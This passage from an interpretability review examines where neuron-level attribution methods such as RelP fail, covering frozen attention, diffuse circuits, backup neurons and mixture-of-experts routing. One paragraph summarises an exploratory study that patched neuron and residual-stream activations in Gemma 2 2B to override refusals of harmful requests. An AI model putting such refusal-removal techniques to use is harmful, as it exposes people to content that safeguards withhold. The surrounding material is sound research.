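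Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether their graphs predict what happens in the original model. When they ablated one feature and measured the effect on another, the graph's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, so the features capture a good deal of how the model behaves. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. The effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

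## Where does attribution to neurons fail?

The approximations in gradient attribution can cause it to miss part of a computation. Experiments have demonstrated some of these failures, mostly in learned features or attention heads. Others follow from the formulas but have not yet been tested on neurons.

### Neurons that change where the model attends

An attention head scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the earlier one. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. RelP holds the weights constant, so its attribution to a neuron includes the effect of what a head copies from that neuron but not the effect of the neuron on the weights.

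Suppose an attention head at the last token can read two earlier positions. The first holds the right answer, and the head would add 4 logits to that answer if it put all its weight there, while the second adds nothing. Their attention scores are 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the head adds 3.52 logits. Suppose also that the entire score of 2 comes from one neuron at the first position, with an activation of 2, and that the neuron affects the head only through this score. Without the neuron, each position would have a weight of 0.5, and the head would add only 2.0 logits.

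The neuron's true effect is therefore 1.52 logits, but its RelP score is zero. Attribution patching gives 0.84, because the ordinary gradient passes through the attention weights but underestimates the effect of a large change. Integrated Gradients on this neuron's activation would give 1.52 with enough steps. RelP misses the effect because of how it protects against saturated attention, and gradient methods in general don't have this defect. The omission is easy to overlook because the neurons that supply the copied answer get credit for the full 3.52 logits, which makes the graph look complete.

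Ablation can reveal that a circuit is missing a neuron that directs attention, because the tests run on the original model with attention free to change. But verb agreement is a weak test for such neurons. The subject is in the same place in "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars", so a neuron that marks it for attention probably has about the same activation in both, and fixing that neuron at its mean changes little. The 200 agreement neurons could therefore pass the test almost perfectly even if the model also needs neurons that direct its attention to the subject.

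The best evidence that frozen attention matters in practice comes from work on learned features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that attribution graphs are useless for many prompts because they don't show why the model attended where it did. In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the answer "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

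In a more revealing example, they asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it said yes. When they replaced "yellow" with "red", it said no. In both cases, the graph led back to mostly generic features on the word "banana", which didn't explain the difference. But one set of heads carried the information when the colour fitted, and another set when it didn't. When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and boosted a "red" one in these heads' query inputs on the "yellow" prompt, attention shifted from one set of heads to the other and the answer changed to "No". RelP graphs of neurons must have the same gap because they use the same frozen weights, but this experiment didn't test neurons.

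To fill the gap, Kamath and colleagues split each attention score into pairs of features. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the reading position and $x_k$ the residual stream at the position it reads, the score is

$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\;\mathbf{f}_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,\mathbf{f}_j,$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features with directions $\mathbf{f}_i$ and $\mathbf{f}_j$. (Bias and error terms make the sum exact.) For the banana, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the score in one set of heads and lowered it in the other.

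Neurons could replace the features in this formula, since each neuron also adds a fixed direction times its activation to the residual stream, but the number of pairs makes this difficult. A head in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, counting from zero, comes after 229,376 neurons at each position, so there are about 53 billion pairs for every two positions. A researcher could hold the query fixed and rank only the neurons on the key side, but would not learn which query-side neurons they interact with. In Llama, $W_{QK}$ also depends on the distance between the two positions.

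Even a full list of pairs explains only the attention scores. Each attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions, so it may matter why a head did not attend somewhere else. Kamath and colleagues can see such inhibitory effects in their data but have to look for them by hand.

Another approach is to pass credit back through the weights as well as the copied values. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) does this with a single forward pass and no gradients. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the method recovered three known connections between attention heads, including whether each ran through queries, keys or values. But someone has to choose how to divide the credit among these three routes, and the versions of the method that use all three give each a third. RelP's half rule, which divides a gated neuron's credit equally between its two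 factors, is a similar choice.

Some recent work on attention would fit neuron circuits well because it trains no dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for readable subspaces of the query and key vectors without SAEs or probes. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes the weights. For one head in the indirect-object circuit, it found components related to prepositions and verbs on the query side and to names on the key side. Ablating components like these shifted the attention pattern. But the labels are broad, and for some heads the method could not isolate an interaction specific to "John" or "Mary".

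*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to make its attention sparse, then traces individual attention weights to features. The explanations are simpler, but they describe the modified model.

Many circuit tracers still hold attention fixed. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, does this and leaves explaining attention to future work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that its graphs hold attention fixed, while the interventions that test them let it change. The paper suggests that this mismatch accounts for some of the failed interventions, but doesn't test the suggestion.

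### Twelve neurons in every circuit

Arora and colleagues removed twelve neurons from their case-study circuits by hand, each from a different layer between 2 and 23. These neurons had appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions. The researchers reasoned that neurons that are always active don't seem to provide useful information about a particular task, but they report no ablation that tests this.

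The case studies use unpaired scores, which can be high for a neuron whose activation hardly changes between prompts. Such a score estimates the effect of setting the neuron's activation to zero, not how much the neuron contributes to the difference between two prompts.

The twelve neurons may therefore be general rather than irrelevant. One of them might raise the logits of all likely answers equally, which wouldn't affect the choice between "Austin" and "Sacramento". Another might keep a later neuron's gate open. If a "say a capital" neuron needs a constant contribution of 3 to its gate to become active, removing the source of that contribution would stop the model from naming capitals, even though the source carries no information about them. A diagram without that source could still explain why this prompt gives "Austin" and another gives "Sacramento", but it wouldn't list everything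 the model needs to answer.

The excluded neurons' effects don't seem to be perfectly constant either, since seven of these neurons had lower scores for non-binary users in the gender search. One of the seven scored at least about twenty times the Dallas circuit's threshold, so the exclusion can remove some of the largest scores, not just small ones.

Fixing the twelve neurons at their averages over ordinary text, and separately setting them to zero, would help to show whether they belong in the circuit. If the first ablation changes which capital the model names, the neurons carry information about the task, so they do belong. If only the second has an effect, and it makes the model worse at both naming the capital and predicting unrelated text, they are general background. If neither does any damage, that would suggest their high scores were an artefact of the attribution method.

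Researchers could also avoid a hand-made list by using each neuron's average activation $\bar v$ as the reference:

$$\big(v(x)-\bar v\big)\cdot\frac{\partial\tilde m}{\partial v}.$$

A constant neuron then scores close to zero without having to be removed. But conservation is no longer guaranteed, because the proof for RelP assumes a baseline of zero.

### Behaviour spread over many weak neurons

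Ranking neurons by attribution can find a small circuit only if the model has one. Suppose 2,000 neurons each add 0.002 logits to a preference, for a total of 4 logits. Each neuron contributes 0.05% of the total, so the 0.5% threshold that Arora and colleagues used for the capitals circuits would exclude them all.

If a few stronger neurons passed the threshold on the same prompt, the published circuit would contain only those and look sparse. A short list is therefore evidence of sparsity only if an ablation shows that its neurons are enough. The agreement circuit has passed such a test, but the Dallas circuit has not been tested this way.

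Arithmetic seems to need many more neurons than agreement, with 3,200 for each operation in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Results on the MIB benchmark also suggest that some tasks are much harder to reduce to a list of important units. When plain gradients ranked whole attention heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1 8B, the distance between the circuit and the model was 0.28 for arithmetic but 0.69 for the school science questions, close to the 0.74 for random scores.

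Ranking the connections between these components worked far better on the science questions, so the poor result doesn't show that the computation is diffuse. Keeping or removing a whole MLP layer may just be too crude. Neurons are much finer units and might do better, but Arora and colleagues report no neuron circuits for these questions.

An exploratory post on steering dense neurons in Gemma 2 2B describes a more direct failure. The author took harmful requests that the base model merely echoed and compared them with versions in which an earlier conversation led it to answer. The author then ranked neurons by the difference in their activation between the two versions, multiplied by the gradient, and copied activations from one version to the other. In a successful case, copying the activations of 200 neurons changed the first word of the reply from "How" to "Well".

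In the instruction-tuned version of the model, the first word of a refusal led by 14.4 logits. Copying 1,000 neurons reduced this lead by 5.6 logits and copying 2,000 reduced it by 7.5, so the model still refused. Replacing whole MLP outputs in the late layers didn't help either. Only copying the residual stream at every layer and position helped, so the author suspects that refusal is spread over the model and that attention plays a central role.

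That explanation is plausible but far from established. The author describes the work as exploratory, spent about 20 hours on it, and is unsure whether the results extend to other models and tasks. Getting past the tuned model's refusals also took a different kind of prompt, so the two models weren't tested in the same way. And the gradient estimates became less accurate as the number of neurons grew, so the top 2,000 may not have been the most effective 2,000. This ranking failed to find a sufficient set, but one may still exist.

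A better ranking wouldn't make a diffuse circuit readable. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they have no way to understand diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons. Their evidence that neurons can be interpretable comes from strong activations on single tokens. Informal investigations lead them to suspect that weak activations and patterns over several tokens can be just as interpretable, but they didn't study these cases.

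The neuron may sometimes be the wrong unit. Hundreds of neurons can each add a little to a single direction in the residual stream, and that direction may have a clear meaning even if none of the neurons does. The direction for grammatical number in Gemma 2B shows that a direction spread over many coordinates can control a behaviour. When a behaviour is spread over many neurons, it might make sense to look for such a direction first and then find which neurons write to it.

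### Compensation and competing circuits

Models can adjust when a researcher removes part of them, so an ablation can make an important unit look unimportant. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of a model's attention heads to change its answer, "Sally". They suspected that when one head stopped attending to the name, a head in a later layer began to do so. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. This result supports their explanation, but it is a single test on attention heads, and they left a closer study for later.

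The same thing could happen with neurons. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and a backup neuron is inactive in the intact model but adds 2 if the main neuron is ablated. Ablating the main neuron then lowers that logit by only 1. RelP would give the main neuron a score of about 3, which describes its role in the intact model well but overestimates the effect of removing it. The backup would score zero, because its unpaired score is a gradient times its activation, which is zero.

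Attribution on a model with nothing ablated can't find such a backup, but a completeness test can show that the circuit is missing something. In the example, ablating a circuit that contains only the main neuron leaves two thirds of the contribution. The agreement circuits in Llama passed this test, but circuits for other tasks may not. The "state" group that didn't change the answer about Dallas might have had backups. Removing the two groups of transcoder features for addition together did far more damage than expected from their separate effects.

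Ablation scores also can't identify a unique circuit when many neurons make similar contributions. If 300 neurons contribute equally and independently to a preference, keeping any 270 of them preserves 90% of it, and ablating those 270 leaves 10%. The more than $10^{41}$ possible choices of 270 neurons therefore all get the same faithfulness and completeness scores.

Real scores are less even, and the top of a ranking is more stable than the rest, as Yao and colleagues found for agreement in Pythia-1B. So it is safer to say that a circuit contains a few particular strong neurons than to call the full list *the* circuit for a task.

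*Query Circuits* (2025) found that the faithfulness score most earlier studies use was unstable for individual questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and didn't reliably track progress as circuits grew. One possible cause is that the score divides by the difference between the intact and fully ablated model's preferences, which can be small. If the preference is 0.3 logits when the model is intact and 0.2 when it is fully ablated, a circuit that gives 0.5 scores 300%, although it is only 0.2 logits away from the intact model. Averaging over many prompts usually hides such cases. *Query Circuits* also compares the circuits for a question and its paraphrases, which would be a useful check on the Dallas circuit.

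### Long answers, larger models and mixtures of experts

Most neuron circuits so far explain the next token. A 500-token reply from Llama 3.1 8B adds about 229 million neuron positions, and explaining each token takes at least one backward pass. Arora and colleagues say their implementation uses hardware inefficiently because it computes many gradients one after another.

Attribution is harder for longer answers because the model chooses each token and then reads it back as input, and an ordinary gradient can't pass through this choice. More computing power wouldn't remove this difficulty. If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" and then "Austin", a circuit for "Austin" can begin at the written word "Texas". Explaining why the model wrote "Texas" takes another circuit, and even together the two circuits don't show what the model would have written after a different choice. The studies of distress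 and medical advice measured effects on whole replies, but they traced neurons from selected tokens.

The evidence also comes from models much smaller than the largest current ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski's main results cover models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and the largest in *ADAG* was Qwen3 32B. Arora and colleagues argue that their method is tractable for large models because it has no SAEs to load into memory, but this doesn't show that circuits stay small or that RelP stays accurate. RelP did worst in the largest model that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested, though one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

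Many large models also use mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers in place of ordinary MLP layers. Each MoE layer contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small network, called a router, that sends each token to only a few of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that most open frontier models are MoE models, whereas the transcoders in their main study all imitate dense models.

Neurons may work well in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, because an MoE layer has many more neurons than a dense layer that uses similar compute. This leaves more room for specialised neurons, and only those in the chosen experts are active. Arora and colleagues suggest that such designs favour sparse circuits. Early evidence is encouraging. For 20.1% of the word pairs tested in Gemma 4 26B A4B, an MoE model, the best neuron's strongest example contained the target pair, compared with close to 0% in the dense Gemma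 3 4B. This shows that some neurons are more specific in the MoE model, but it doesn't directly measure the size of circuits.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the MLP layer. In practice this rules out transcoders for MoE models, whose layers already have so many neurons. But in preliminary work they found signs of superposition within a single MoE layer, which they didn't pursue, so having more neurons may reduce the problem of mixed meanings but not eliminate it.

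RelP would also need a rule for the router, because its rules for Llama don't include one. A neuron can matter by changing which expert receives the token. Suppose the router picks the expert with the highest score, and a neuron raises one expert's score from 0.49 to 0.51 while the other's stays at 0.50. The token then goes to a different expert, which changes all the computation that follows. The gradient through this choice is zero on either side of the switch, and the rejected expert has no activations to receive attribution. Holding the choice of expert constant would therefore create a second blind spot like the one for attention.

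Mean ablation also needs a new rule for which tokens to average over. An expert's neurons have activations only on the tokens the router sends to that expert, so a neuron's mean could be taken over those tokens alone or over all tokens, with zeros for the rest. If an expert receives 5% of tokens and a neuron's average activation on them is 2.0, its mean is 2.0 by the first method and 0.1 by the second. A circuit could pass the faithfulness test with one of these values and fail with the other.
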